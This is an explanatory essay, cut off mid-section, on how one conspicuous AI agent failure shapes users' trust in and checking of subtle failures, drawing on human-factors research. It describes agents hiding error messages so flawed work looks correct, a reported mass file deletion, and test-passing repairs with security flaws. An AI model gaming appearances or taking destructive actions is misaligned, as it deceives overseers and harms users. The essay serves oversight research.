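# How one conspicuous failure by an AI agent changes the way people oversee its subtle failures

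## What counts as a conspicuous failure, a subtle failure and oversight

An AI agent carries out a task of several steps for a user, taking actions such as editing files or running commands. The user usually stays responsible for the result and so has to catch the agent's errors, some of which are much easier to catch than others. Suppose two agents each write code that totals a customer's bill. The first agent's code fails its tests, which are short programs that compare its output with known right answers, and a red error message appears before anyone uses the code. The second agent's code passes every test but ignores refunds, so a customer with $120 of charges and a $30 refund is billed $120 instead of $90. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, planted a bug of this second kind in an experiment with programmers.

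The failed test is a conspicuous failure, an error the user notices without looking for it. The missing refund is a subtle failure, an error the user finds only by checking the right thing. Here the user would have to check a bill that includes a refund, because a bill with only charges comes to $120 whether the code is correct or faulty. The two agents may even have written the same faulty line. If only one project's tests happened to include a refund, the mistake would cause a failed test in that project and go unnoticed in the other.

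The question of how a conspicuous failure changes the way people handle subtle ones is older than AI agents. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, have written about trust in automation since at least the 1970s, and most of the vocabulary for overseeing agents comes from their work. Lee and See, in *Trust in automation* (2004), recount how the cruise ship Royal Majesty drifted off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation malfunctioned. The crew did not step in, and the ship ran aground.

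### Trust, reliance and verification

Trust is a person's belief that a system will do a task well, without being sure of it. Lee and See define trust similarly, but call it an attitude that rests on beliefs. Reliance is acting on the system's output. Verification is gathering evidence that could show the output to be wrong. Rerunning an example that contains no refund does not verify how the system handles refunds, because it could not reveal an error in them.

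How much people trust an agent often doesn't match how much they rely on it or verify its work. A developer may tell her colleagues that she doesn't trust her coding agent, then rely on it completely, approving every command unchecked because the work is due at five. A colleague may think highly of the same agent and still work out two bills by hand because real money is involved. Someone who surveyed only their trust would wrongly conclude that he was the careless one.

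Lee and See explain that trust "guides, but does not completely determine, reliance", because workload, time and confidence in one's own skill also affect reliance. *Do We Know What They Know We Know?* (2026) reports an example from interviews with students, who trusted human experts more than AI systems but relied more on the AI systems. They rated the experts as more knowledgeable, but social barriers made the experts harder to approach. This makes it hard to infer people's trust from their behaviour, though interviews cannot show how common the pattern is.

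According to *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026), studies commonly count how often people follow an AI system's predictions and use that count to measure both well-matched trust and appropriate reliance. However, *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) notes that a person may accept an answer because they had already reached it themselves. The meaning of a finding that "trust fell" therefore depends on whether the experimenters recorded what people said, what they accepted or what they checked.

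### Calibration, complacency and errors of reliance

Calibration is the match between a person's trust in a system and the system's reliability. If an agent gets nine tasks in ten right, a user who expects nine is well calibrated, one who expects ten overtrusts it, and one who expects five distrusts it. *Exploring Trust Calibration in XAI* (2026) points out that a trust questionnaire cannot measure calibration on its own, because someone has to compare the answers with what the system can do.

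Lee and See use the term functional specificity for how far a person's trust distinguishes between the parts and functions of a system. An agent might handle files almost perfectly but make frequent mistakes in arithmetic. A user who expects the same middling performance on both could be right on average, but check the file operations too much and the arithmetic too little.

Complacency means checking an automated system less than its error rate warrants, so leaving something unchecked is not always complacent. People whom Dissanayake and colleagues interviewed about their everyday use of AI said they checked less when little was at stake, which seems sensible for a throwaway prototype. But users have to estimate the error rate from the errors they notice. Suppose an agent makes a mistake in 5 tasks out of 50, one conspicuous and four subtle, and the user misses all four subtle ones. The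 user would then think the agent fails 2% of the time when it actually fails 10% of the time, and would be complacent if they checked only as much as a 2% error rate warrants.

Relying on a system too much leads to two kinds of mistake. A commission error is following its wrong advice or accepting its wrong output, as when a user signs off the faulty bill. An omission error is missing a problem because the system gave no warning of it. *AI-induced deskilling in orthopedic surgery* traces both to a 1997 analysis of automation by Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley. The distinction was easy to draw when machines were used mainly to raise alarms.

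*Silent Success* (2026) describes a modern omission trap in a release gate, an automated check that software must pass before publication. The gate reported success in only 48 seconds because it was skipping the half of its checks that were failing. The screen looked the same whether the gate had found no problems or had not looked for any. With agents, the two kinds of error often occur together because the same system does the work and reports on how it went. For example, a user who accepts the faulty bill because no warning appeared has made both errors.

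### Severity and noticeability

An error's severity is the harm it does if nobody corrects it, and its noticeability is the chance that a user notices it during ordinary checking. Engineers who design dependable systems have long graded a failure's consequences separately from whether the system signals it, and the same separation is useful for agents.

Some severe errors are impossible to overlook. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* covers a developer's allegation that Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, deleted that many of his files in under two minutes. Other severe errors are hard to see, such as the security flaws in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026), which collects software repairs by agents that pass their tests but are insecure. The study used an automated scanner to find candidates, and reviewers manually rejected 82 of them. The remaining cases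 are a conservative count because scanners also miss flaws.

Minor errors can also be conspicuous or subtle. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, interviewed 17 developers who use software agents, and one described skimming new code for functions that nobody needs. A harmless leftover function is easy to miss, unlike a misspelled button label.

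| | Conspicuous | Subtle |
|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | An agent deletes 48,000 of a developer's files, as alleged in the TechRadar story | An agent's repair passes its tests and leaves a security flaw, as in *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* |
| **Minor** | An agent misspells the label on a button that every visitor sees | An agent leaves behind a function that nothing uses |

Users can misjudge an agent when they base their trust on the errors they notice, because some minor errors are conspicuous and some severe ones are subtle. For example, a misspelled button lowers a user's opinion of the agent, while a security flaw they don't notice leaves it unchanged.

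The difference between the columns is one of degree. In the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, all the silent defects passed the checks that participants had to run, but the share of participants who found and fixed them ranged from 8% for one task to 75% for another. A few cases also fit the definitions poorly.

A billing error that comes to light months later is subtle when the user accepts the code and very conspicuous when a customer complains. It makes most sense to class it by how it appeared at acceptance, when the user could still have fixed it easily. In the meantime, other work may be built on the error, and the agent is unlikely to flag it. *FeatureArc* (2026), a benchmark in which coding agents extend the same software in stages, found that after a failed stage, the agent did not notice the earlier error in 94.9% of the stages that followed. It repaired the error in 34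 of the 50 stages where it did notice, so the problem was mostly detection.

Some errors are obvious to an expert and invisible to everyone else, so how noticeable an error is depends on who is looking as well as on the error. In Dissanayake and colleagues' experiment, self-rated beginners fixed 17% of the silent defects, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%. There were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers, so the exact figures deserve little weight, but the direction is what one would expect. A developer who had released a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month before, told Dhanorkar and colleagues, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." He may well have been right, but he was in a poor position to know.

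Near misses are harder to classify, and it helps to ask what would have happened if nobody had stepped in. If an agent asks permission to delete the wrong folder and the user refuses, the error is still severe, because only the refusal prevented the damage. The case is different when luck, rather than a person, prevents the harm. *Fidelity Is Not Enough* (2026), a study of agents that extract values from technical datasheets, includes 25 test runs in which the agent had no tools for cross-checking its answer and the experiment fixed the answer at an acceptable value. The severity in each run was therefore nil, although answering without cross-checking would eventually let a bad value through. A user looking only at the answers could not have noticed the problem. A rule that read the log of the agent's actions flagged all 25 runs, but it was almost certain to, because the experiment had removed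 the tools whose absence the rule detects.

### How a user can oversee an agent

Oversight is everything a person does to catch and correct an agent's errors. A user has four main occasions for it:

- **Approval before an action.** The agent proposes a step and waits. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) notes that Claude Code asks users to approve each action by default, though they can let it proceed without asking.
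- **Interruption.** The user stops the agent while it is working, to correct it or to supply something it lacks.
- **Review of the result.** The user reads the finished work, tries it out or runs tests on it.
- **Later audit.** Someone goes back over work that the user has already accepted, perhaps on a schedule, perhaps after a complaint.

The developers whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed said they also wrote standing instructions, listed things the agent must never delete and drafted plans with it before it began work. These steps prevent errors more than they catch them, but the developers sometimes used them expressly for oversight.

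Each occasion for oversight suits different errors. Approval is the best moment to stop a destructive command, because by the time of review the files may be gone. It is much less useful against the billing fault, because the request to edit a file looks harmless and the user would have to read the proposed code closely and think of refunds. Interruption also helps little, because the agent never appears to be in trouble. Review could catch the fault if the user tests a bill with a refund, and so could an audit that compares a month of invoices with the refunds the company granted.

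Working hard at oversight doesn't guarantee that it succeeds, so Dissanayake and colleagues measure it in three ways: how careful and confident people feel (perceived oversight), what they visibly do to seek or weigh evidence (behavioural oversight) and whether they find and fix the defect (effective oversight). A programmer who spends an afternoon running tests and feels thorough, but still releases the billing fault, has shown the first two kinds of oversight without the third.

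### The argument under test

Put together, these distinctions allow a precise statement of a worry about where oversight of agents is heading. It has four premises:

1. After a conspicuous failure, trust falls by more than the cost of the error warrants.
2. Users miss most subtle failures.
3. The extra checking that a conspicuous failure prompts does not reach the subtle ones.
4. What users punish shapes agents and the products built around them.

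Oversight drifts toward rewarding appearances when people mainly punish the errors they can see, whether by rejecting work, giving it a low rating or switching to a competitor. This encourages cosmetic behaviour, which makes an agent's work look better to an overseer without making it more correct or safer. An agent might, for example, write code that hides an error message and carries on with incomplete data. The program no longer crashes, but the failure is now subtle and at least as severe.

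None of the premises is obvious, though the one about trust has some background support. *Decision-making efficiency with aided information* notes that people often underestimate the reliability of imperfect automation, possibly because they expect it to be flawless. But a large drop in trust after a minor error may be justified. Although a misspelled button does almost no harm, it may be a fair sign that the agent was careless in places the user has not looked. Showing that trust fell too far would require knowing how well visible errors predict hidden ones.

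The premise about punishment concerns companies as much as users. Developers can test their agents against answers the agents never see, and may use those tests to penalise subtle failures that customers miss. User reactions would then be one of several influences, and the drift could be weak.

Most of the disagreement is probably about what the extra checking covers. If a user who has just seen a test fail goes on to try a bill with a refund, the conspicuous failure has helped to expose a subtle one, so even an exaggerated loss of trust has done some good. Rerunning only the failed tests would not have this benefit.

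## Why one conspicuous failure lowers trust so much

Trust in a machine tends to build slowly and fall fast. Lee and Moray showed this in 1992 with a simulated pasteurisation plant, where participants ran two pumps and a heater and chose whether to control each by hand or leave it to the automation. Participants completed 60 trials over three days and rated their trust out of ten after each trial. *Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (Yang, Schemanske and Searle, 2021) reports that trust rose gradually while the pump worked properly and dropped steeply after trials 26 and 40, when the experimenters made the pump respond inaccurately.

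The argument under test holds only if trust drops steeply and the size of the drop depends on things other than the damage, such as how easy the task looks to a person or how recently the error happened. If trust fell in proportion to the damage, a user's distrust would be a decent guide to which errors matter.

### How far trust falls after an error

Yang and colleagues measured trust after every trial of a memory test with 75 people. Participants first viewed 150 pictures for two seconds each. In each of 40 trials, they then saw a pair of pictures and picked the one they had seen before. An automated aid then recommended the left or right picture. Participants made a final choice, learned whether it was correct, and rated their trust in the aid from 0 to 100. The aid was right in 70%, 80% or 90% of trials, depending on the group, and participants knew only that it was imperfect.

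| First choice | Aid's recommendation | Final choice | Average change in trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | Right | +1.2 |
| Wrong | Right | Right | +1.9 |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | +1.6 |
| Right | Wrong | Right | −3.7 |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | −4.2 |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | −5.0 |

The cleanest comparison is between trials in which the participant chose correctly both times. In those trials, a right recommendation raised trust by 1.2 points and a wrong one lowered it by 3.7, so one error cancelled the gain from about three successes. Reliability made no significant difference to the size of these changes, even though participants with the least reliable aid saw 12 errors in 40 trials. This counts against the idea that people react strongly only because failures are rare. The imbalance doesn't prove that people overreact, since changes of that size would keep trust steady for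 an aid that is right about three times in four.

The drops in trust were also small, at most 5 points in 100 on average. The pump faults seem to have lowered trust more, and the first came after 25 trials without a fault. A long clean record might make a first failure more shocking, or a faulty pump might matter more to people than a bad hint in a memory test. The two experiments differ in too many ways to tell.

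### Errors that a person would not make

Some errors look worse because a person would have avoided them easily. Human-factors researchers tested this with an automated aid for spotting targets. In their first experiment, the aid missed targets on either easy or difficult trials. In the second, they also varied whether it missed targets or raised false alarms. Participants who saw the aid fail on easy trials mistrusted it more than those who saw it fail only on difficult ones. They also disagreed with it more on difficult trials, where they presumably most needed help, and performed worse overall. Misses and false alarms had similar effects.

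The memory test contains a weaker hint of the same thing. When a wrong recommendation led to a wrong final answer, trust fell by 5.0 points if the participant had first got the answer right alone, and by 4.2 points if they had not. The difference was not quite statistically significant.

Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, suggest that people judge an AI system much as an examiner judges a pupil. In their model, the system has a single level of ability, and its chance of success rises with ability and falls with the difficulty of the task. Nearly everyone passes an easy task, so failing one is strong evidence of low ability. Failing a hard task is weak evidence, because able pupils fail hard tasks too.

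Suppose, as an invented example, that an agent is equally likely to be strong or weak. A strong agent succeeds on 98% of easy tasks and 50% of hard ones, and a weak agent on 80% and 20%. Before seeing any results, a user should expect the agent to succeed on a hard task 35% of the time. If it then fails a hard task, the chance that it is strong drops from 50% to 38%, and the user should expect success on the next hard task 32% of the time. If it fails an easy task instead, the chance that it is strong drops to 9%, and the expected success rate on hard tasks drops to 23%. The easy failure lowers the user's expectations more than three times as much as the hard one, even if both failures do the same harm.

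So far the reasoning is sound. The trouble starts when the user has to decide which tasks are easy, because people know what other people find easy and seldom know what an AI system finds easy. Dreyfuss and Raux call the substitution of one for the other human projection, and they write it as a weighted average:

perceived AI difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual AI difficulty

The weight λ runs from 0, for a user who does not project at all, to 1, for a user who judges difficulty entirely by what humans find hard. Projection does no harm when the tasks that are hard for humans are also hard for the system. When they differ, a user will take a mistake on a task that is easy for humans as a sign of general incompetence, even if the system makes such mistakes however capable it is.

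Dreyfuss and Raux looked for a case where an AI's failures don't depend on how hard people find the problems, and found one in ChatGPT, using GPT-3.5 as it stood in August 2023. They gave it 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the people they recruited, and it failed roughly a fifth of the problems whether people found them easy or hard. Failing a problem meant for ten-year-olds therefore revealed no more about its ability than failing one meant for school leavers. GPT-3.5 is several generations old, and current models would fail far fewer of these problems, so this pattern applies only to that model and that test. The experiments measured how people reason about such failures, which has probably changed less.

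In the first experiment, 911 participants each estimated ChatGPT's chances of solving ten problems, and 222 others estimated the chances of a randomly chosen person. On average, people gave ChatGPT about a 90% chance on the easiest problems and 65% on the hardest. The estimates for ChatGPT should not have fallen with difficulty at all, but they fell about half as steeply as the estimates for a person.

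A second stage, with 809 participants judging ChatGPT and 231 judging a person, tested how a failure changes these beliefs. Each participant estimated the chance of success on one hard problem, saw how ChatGPT or the person had done on a different problem, and then estimated again. Failures lowered the estimates modestly more when the problem was one that people find easy. Dreyfuss and Raux report that failing a problem that 9% of people get wrong lowered estimates for ChatGPT by about 5 percentage points more than failing one that 77% get wrong. The difference for a human test-taker was about 11 points, so participants were no harsher on ChatGPT than on a person for failing easy problems.

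The same reasoning can also inflate trust. A user who has watched an agent solve something very hard may see no reason to check its arithmetic. Success on a hard problem raised estimates of ChatGPT by about 13 points more than success on an easy one. In a separate experiment, participants made 60 decisions about whether to give a problem to a person or to an AI system that solved 66% of both grade-school and high-school problems. People did better than the system on the grade-school problems and much worse on the high-school ones. Even so, 34% of participants who met the system as "Morgan", with a human-like logo, ended up giving it both kinds of problem, compared with 15% of those who met it as a black box. Each group had fewer than 60 people, but the direction of the difference fits the model.

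The clearest evidence that trust falls for reasons besides the harm a failure does comes from Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData. Dewey matches each question to an answer that people have already vetted, so when it fails, it usually gives a good answer to a different question. Dreyfuss and Raux collected pairs of real failures in which two users had asked the same thing. Other parents had rated both answers equally useless, but one misunderstanding much more reasonable than the other. For example, Dewey could answer a question about which car seat to buy with advice on where to install a car seat or with a discussion of baby food brands.

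The main experiment had 905 participants, all current or expectant parents. Each read three useful chatbot answers followed by two useless ones, which were reasonable misunderstandings for half the participants and unreasonable ones for the rest. Belief in the chatbot's accuracy fell 80% further after the unreasonable errors than after the reasonable ones, and trust fell 75% further. At the end, 39% of the people who had seen unreasonable errors chose a link to the chatbot over a link to parenting articles, compared with 49% of the others. Over the next three weeks, 1.3% of the first group used the chatbot, compared with 3.3% of the second, but that is only about 6 people compared with 15.

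The answers were equally useless, so a difference in usefulness cannot explain the gap. Part of it might arise because some errors were easier to notice. A discussion of baby food is clearly not advice on car seats, but advice on installing a seat might look like a useful answer at a glance. Dreyfuss and Raux warned the parents who rated usefulness about this risk. Some participants in the main experiment may have skimmed the reasonable errors without noticing that they were failures. Under either explanation, an error reduced trust less the more it resembled a human misunderstanding.

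### Outcomes, severity and timing

Outcome bias means judging a decision by how things turned out instead of by how good the decision was. Yang and colleagues found signs of it in the memory test, on trials where the participant's first choice was right and the aid's recommendation was wrong. Trust fell by 3.7 points when participants kept their answer and by 5.0 points when they switched to the aid's. The aid had made the same mistake in both cases, but participants seem to have partly forgiven it when it didn't lead them to a wrong answer.

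Resentment at being misled could also explain the result, because the participants whose final answer was wrong had abandoned a correct answer on the aid's advice. They may have minded this more than losing the point, and the comparison cannot separate the two. Good outcomes did not raise trust in the same way. When the aid's recommendation was right, participants trusted it about equally whether their final answer was right or wrong.

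People only partly forgive a harmless error, whether a machine or a person makes it. Kim, Daneshi and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Trust Effects of Corrective AI in Expert Advisory Workflows*, had 157 people plan a course schedule with a human advisor. In some conditions the advisor overlooked an invalid course, and either the advisor or an AI assistant corrected the mistake before the schedule was final, so every participant got a valid schedule. Those who saw the mistake still trusted the advisor less and were less willing to use the advisor again. Their trust in the AI assistant did not rise, even when it had caught the error.

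In the experiment reported in *Exploring Trust and Performance in Human-Automation Interaction*, 35 students matched rotated images over 60 trials. In each trial, they gave an answer, saw an automated system's prediction and then answered again. Trust fell most when the system endorsed a student's wrong answer. Similarly, a pharmacist might put the wrong pills in a bottle and get a green light from the system that scans it. Nothing would prompt the pharmacist to look again, so this would be a subtle failure. The students presumably lost trust over such mistakes only because they found out that their answers were wrong.

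In *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025) varied both the severity and the timing of an AI system's mistake. Their 364 participants imagined they were military operators or social media moderators protecting children, and reviewed 14 images that the system had classified. Most participants saw one mistake, always a false alarm about something harmless. The mistake was either severe or mild, as judged beforehand by 117 other people, and came first, last or at a random point. A comparison group saw no mistake. Everyone then rated their trust from 1 to 5.

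| | Error first | Error at a random point | Error last | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Severe** | 2.98 | 3.05 | 2.72 | 3.40 |
| **Mild** | 3.24 | 3.27 | 3.30 | 3.26 |

Severe errors lowered trust, most of all when they came last, while mild errors made almost no difference. One participant wrote, "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one." Neither group in the last column saw any error, yet their averages differ by 0.14, which gives a sense of the noise.

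This doesn't fit the premise well, because here trust did vary with the severity of the error. But the participants had help that users of agents rarely get. They learned the right classification after every image, and in the sample that Freel and colleagues published, the feedback also described the error as very minor. An agent's user has to work out how serious an error is, and may not know until much later.

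A severe mistake may lower trust more when it comes late. Compared with the average for people who saw no error, a severe mistake lowered trust by about 0.35 points when it came at the start and 0.61 when it came at the end. Freel and colleagues attribute this to recency bias, the tendency to give recent events too much weight, and note that a late error also leaves no time for trust to recover. However, the combined effect of severity and timing was not statistically significant once they left out the groups that saw no error. Earlier experiments with robots also disagree, with late failures lowering trust the most in one and severe early failures in another.

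Freel and colleagues' evidence that people are less forgiving in a military setting is weak. They draw this conclusion because the significant differences between individual conditions all came from the military scenario. But severe late errors also lowered trust in the social media scenario, though not significantly, and a direct test found no reliable sign that the pattern differed between the two scenarios.

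### Whether people abandon a machine after seeing it err

*Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) is the usual source for the claim that people give up on a machine once they have seen it fail. Participants chose whether to tie their rewards to forecasts from a statistical algorithm or from a human. According to the paper, those who had watched the algorithm perform had less confidence in it and were less likely to choose it over a worse human forecaster, even if they had just watched it beat the human. The paper attributes this to people losing confidence faster in an algorithm than in a person after seeing both make the same mistake.

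*The role of trust in automation reliance* (Dzindolet, Peterson and colleagues, 2003) had reported something similar in three studies with students. Participants initially assumed that an automated aid was trustworthy. After seeing it make errors, they distrusted even a reliable aid, unless the experimenters had explained why it might err. The explanation raised both trust and reliance, even when the aid did not deserve it. Kim and colleagues cite this research as evidence that feedback about errors helps people calibrate their trust, but that reading seems too generous. Today's agents can readily produce plausible explanations for their errors, which might restore trust whether or not the agents have become more reliable.

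Other research points the opposite way. In *Algorithm appreciation*, Logg, Minson and Moore (2019) describe six experiments in which ordinary people followed advice more closely when they believed it came from an algorithm rather than a person. The researchers measured how far people moved from their own first estimate toward the advice. Someone who guesses 100, hears 200 and settles on 150 has moved halfway. People favoured the algorithm even though they could not see how it worked.

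The two findings can be reconciled. Dietvorst and colleagues describe what happens after people see an algorithm err, and someone who preferred the algorithm until then can still react badly to the error. Dreyfuss and Raux's participants gave ChatGPT an 80% chance of success on average, against 64% for a random person. Of their estimates for ChatGPT, 43% were exactly 100%, so any failure in those cases would fall short of what they expected. Dreyfuss and Raux suggest that human projection, which can make people too optimistic or too pessimistic, may help explain the conflicting evidence.

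People also don't always stop using a machine when they lose confidence in it. Freel and colleagues describe an experiment, reported by Parasuraman and Riley, in which people kept relying on an automated engine monitor after a simulated catastrophic failure. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) reports three further studies in which people would use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify its forecasts, even slightly. People can usually edit an agent's work, so an experiment with an all-or-nothing choice may exaggerate how readily they would abandon the agent.

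People can also keep the agent and watch it more closely. Lee (1992), in *Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation*, ran four experiments with the simulated pasteurisation plant and found that operators monitored automation more often when they distrusted it. Lee could account for 61% to 86% of the variation in how much operators used the automatic controls, but only by combining trust with their confidence in their own manual skill and their individual leanings for or against automation. An operator who distrusts the automatic pump control may well keep using it if they trust their own manual control even less.

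### How trust recovers

Lee and Moray modelled trust after each trial as depending on trust after the previous trial, the plant's output, and whether a fault had occurred. Part of each rating carries over to the next, so a single fault keeps trust lower for a while. If the carry-over were 80%, for example, a 3-point drop would shrink to about 1 point after five trials. Lee likewise found that the effects of a fault spread over several trials. In this model, trust recovers gradually as long as the machine keeps working.

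Later experiments offer some support. In the memory test, participants whose aid made 4 errors in 40 trials finished with an average trust of 82 out of 100, while those whose aid made 8 errors finished at 74. One of Freel and colleagues' participants, whose classifier got the first image wrong and the rest right, wrote that it "went from bad AI tool to surprisingly really good AI tool". But after a severe first error in the military scenario, some participants stayed wary however well the system did afterward.

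In an experiment by the Cognitive and Motor Performance Lab, a university research group, people worked with automation whose reliability rose from 50% to 100% over 300 trials. Their trust kept falling throughout, even after the automation had stopped making mistakes. The lab gave participants no direct feedback on performance, and it suspects that those who had given up on the automation stopped checking whether it was right. This explanation is plausible, because people can't regain trust in a machine from successes they don't see. But the only account of the experiment is a short blog post without detailed results, so the finding deserves caution.

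People can, however, also regain trust when they mistake errors for successes. Participants in the memory test and the image experiment received feedback on every trial, so they could not make this mistake. An agent's user mostly sees whether the work looks right. If the agent misspells a button label on Monday, and on Tuesday writes code that runs without an error message but produces a wrong total, the user is likely to count Tuesday's work as a success and regain some of the trust lost on Monday.

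## Whether distrust spreads from one kind of error to another

After finding a misspelled button label, a user might read labels more carefully but trust the agent's billing code as much as before, or she might start checking everything. The misspelling can help expose subtle failures in the billing code only if some of her distrust carries over to the code.

Researchers call trust component-specific when people judge each part of a system separately, and system-wide when they judge the system as a whole. Lopez, Watkins and Pak (2022) give the example of a car in *Enhancing component-specific trust with consumer automated systems through humanness design*. If the adaptive cruise control fails, a driver with component-specific trust loses trust only in the cruise control, while a driver with system-wide trust also becomes wary of the car's other automated features. Component-specific trust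 is better when the parts are independent, because it avoids unnecessary checks. But if a processing plant is safe only when every part works, it may be right to stop using the whole plant after one failure.

### Missed alarms and wrong diagnoses

The best evidence that distrust stays where the failure happened is *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008). The researchers recruited 24 engineering students to supervise a spacecraft's simulated life-support system, and excluded one who did not follow the procedure. An automated aid had two functions. It raised an alarm when something broke, and it then diagnosed the fault and proposed a repair. Students could check both the alarms and the diagnoses by clicking to reveal tank levels, gas flows and graphs of recent readings, but each reading disappeared after ten seconds, and the students also had two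 small side tasks.

Every student heard that the aid might fail and that they should cross-check it. For about half of them, the aid raised no alarm for two of the ten faults in training. For the others, it handled all ten correctly. People can easily overlook a missed alarm, so the experimenters told students after each training unit how well they had detected the faults, which made a normally subtle failure conspicuous.

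The test lasted 100 minutes and contained 14 faults. The aid raised no alarm for the tenth and thirteenth faults and misdiagnosed the last.

| | Missed alarms in training | Warning only |
|---|---|---|
| Readings checked per minute while no alarm was showing | 19.1 | 14.4 |
| Failed to notice the first missed alarm in the test | 18% | 80% |
| Failed to notice the second missed alarm in the test | 18% | 22% |
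| Share of relevant readings checked before accepting a diagnosis | about 60% | about 60% |
| Accepted the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Students who had already experienced missed alarms watched the system more closely, and far more of them caught the next one. The percentages apparently represent only 8 out of 10 of these students compared with 2 out of 11 of the others, but the gap is large enough to be convincing. It closed by the second missed alarm, presumably because the others had learned the same lesson from the first.

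None of this made students more careful about diagnoses. Comparing how the two groups handled the wrong diagnosis is weaker evidence than it looks, because by then the aid had missed alarms in both groups. But the groups also checked the first nine diagnoses equally thoroughly, and that comparison is cleaner because the aid had not yet failed anyone in the test. With 23 people, though, Bahner and colleagues could easily have missed a modest effect. Stronger evidence is that about three-quarters of all the students followed the wrong diagnosis, even though the aid had already twice failed to warn each of them during the test.

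Students who caught the wrong diagnosis had checked 89% of the relevant readings for earlier faults, compared with 49% for those who accepted it. Students who watched more closely for missed alarms were no more or less likely to catch the wrong diagnosis. Students seem to have had separate checking habits for each job.

Manzey, Bahner and Hueper had run the reverse of this experiment in 2006. According to Bahner and colleagues' summary, participants who received wrong diagnoses from the aid in training later checked its diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not watch the system more closely when the aid was showing no alarm. The finding about monitoring came from an exploratory analysis, so it would be weak evidence on its own, but it fits the later experiment well.

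The lesson of a conspicuous failure does carry over to subtle failures within the same function. Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, gave 88 students a similar simulation in which the aid's final diagnosis was always wrong. Half the students had also received a wrong diagnosis at the start. That early failure was hard to miss because the alarm stayed red after a wrong repair, but students could catch the final one only by checking and understanding the readings. Two of the 44 students with the early failure accepted the final diagnosis, compared with nine of the 44 without it. The conspicuous failure helped students catch the subtle one, but both were wrong diagnoses from the same aid.

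### When distrust does spread

In two experiments with a simulated process plant, Muir and Moray (1996), in *Trust in automation. Part II*, found that any sign of incompetence in the automation lowered trust, even if it did not affect the plant's overall performance. Distrust in one function of an automatic component also reduced trust in another function of the same component, but it did not spread to an independent component or to other systems.

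This conflicts with the life-support experiments, where one aid also performed two functions and distrust stayed with the function that had failed. The older result may be less secure. In *Revisiting human-machine trust*, Lee, Yamani and colleagues (2021) followed the same procedure with undergraduates and could not reproduce Muir and Moray's account of how trust develops, in which it begins as faith and only later rests on dependability and predictability. The replication did not address whether distrust spreads between functions, so its failure is a reason for caution about that finding more than a refutation of it.

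Distrust spread more widely in experiments where people used several aids side by side. In *Using Multiple Imperfect Diagnostic Automation* (Keller and Rice, 2009), 36 participants monitored two gauges while steering a simulated drone. Each gauge had its own automated aid, and the aids differed in reliability. Participants seemed to combine their experience of both aids into one estimate of the whole system's reliability, so the worse aid lowered their trust in the better one.

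With only two gauges, a single bad aid makes up half the system, so some general suspicion seems reasonable. Later experiments used more gauges, so each aid made up less of the system. *Applying the Reliance-Compliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Geels, Rice and colleagues, 2011) used four gauges with aids that were either 70% or 100% reliable. Information and feedback about the aids improved participants' overall performance, but how often they agreed with each aid still suggested largely system-wide trust. *Applying the Compliance-Reliance Model to System-Wide Trust Theory in an Aviation Task* (Tunstall, Geels-Blair and Rice, 2013) used eight gauges. One aid was 70% reliable and the other seven were perfect, but the faulty aid still made people depend less on the others.

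Distrust rarely spreads completely. Lopez and colleagues, in a review of this research, describe a pull-down effect in which the reliable parts lose some trust, but less than the faulty one. They also describe an attempt to prevent this by giving participants four drones that differed in colour, wing shape and size, but distrust still spread among the drones.

In *What Are the Predictors of System-Wide Trust Loss in Transportation Automation?*, Rice, Winter and colleagues (2016) found the same tendency in people who only read about a failure. In one survey, 94 people imagined a flight. Those who read that the oxygen masks had dropped by mistake trusted the autopilot, flaps, landing gear and even the video screens less than those who read about an uneventful flight. In another, 120 people imagined driving a rental car, and a faulty low-fuel light lowered trust in devices such as the cruise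 control and antilock brakes. How negatively people felt about automation failing predicted who would generalise in this way, although it accounted for only about a fifth of the variation. Age, income and experience were not predictors.

These were ratings of imagined machines, and the respondents paid nothing for being suspicious. Whether they would have checked the brakes is another matter.

In Lopez and colleagues' own experiment, 82 students adjusted the lights in four rooms of a simulated smart home, either by hand or through a voice assistant. Half of them had one assistant with one voice for every room, and the other half had a different assistant in each room, with its own name and voice. Everything worked for the first 12 trials. Over the next 48, the living room lights failed 40% of the time. After each period, students rated their trust in each room's automation from 0 to 100.

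| | One voice, before → after | Four voices, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| **Living room (faulty)** | 47 → 21 | 45 → 24 |
| **Bedroom** | 45 → 68 | 46 → 42 |
| **Kitchen** | 46 → 65 | 45 → 43 |
| **Dining room** | 46 → 63 | 44 → 41 |

With four voices, trust fell reliably only for the living room. With one voice, trust rose in rooms where reliability had not changed. Lopez and colleagues read this as system-wide trust, but a rise is the opposite of distrust spreading. Students may have noticed how well those rooms worked once they had a bad one for comparison. The number of voices made no difference to how often students used the automation, so any effect on their opinions barely showed in their behavior.

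### False alarms and silence

Distrust seems to spread further from some errors than from others. Research on warning systems distinguishes between compliance, which means acting when an alarm sounds, and reliance, which means carrying on without precautions while the alarm is silent. "Reliance on silence" is a clearer name for the second, since it is narrower than relying on a system's output in general. In principle, false alarms should reduce only compliance and missed alarms should reduce only reliance on silence, which would be component-specific trust applied to kinds of error.

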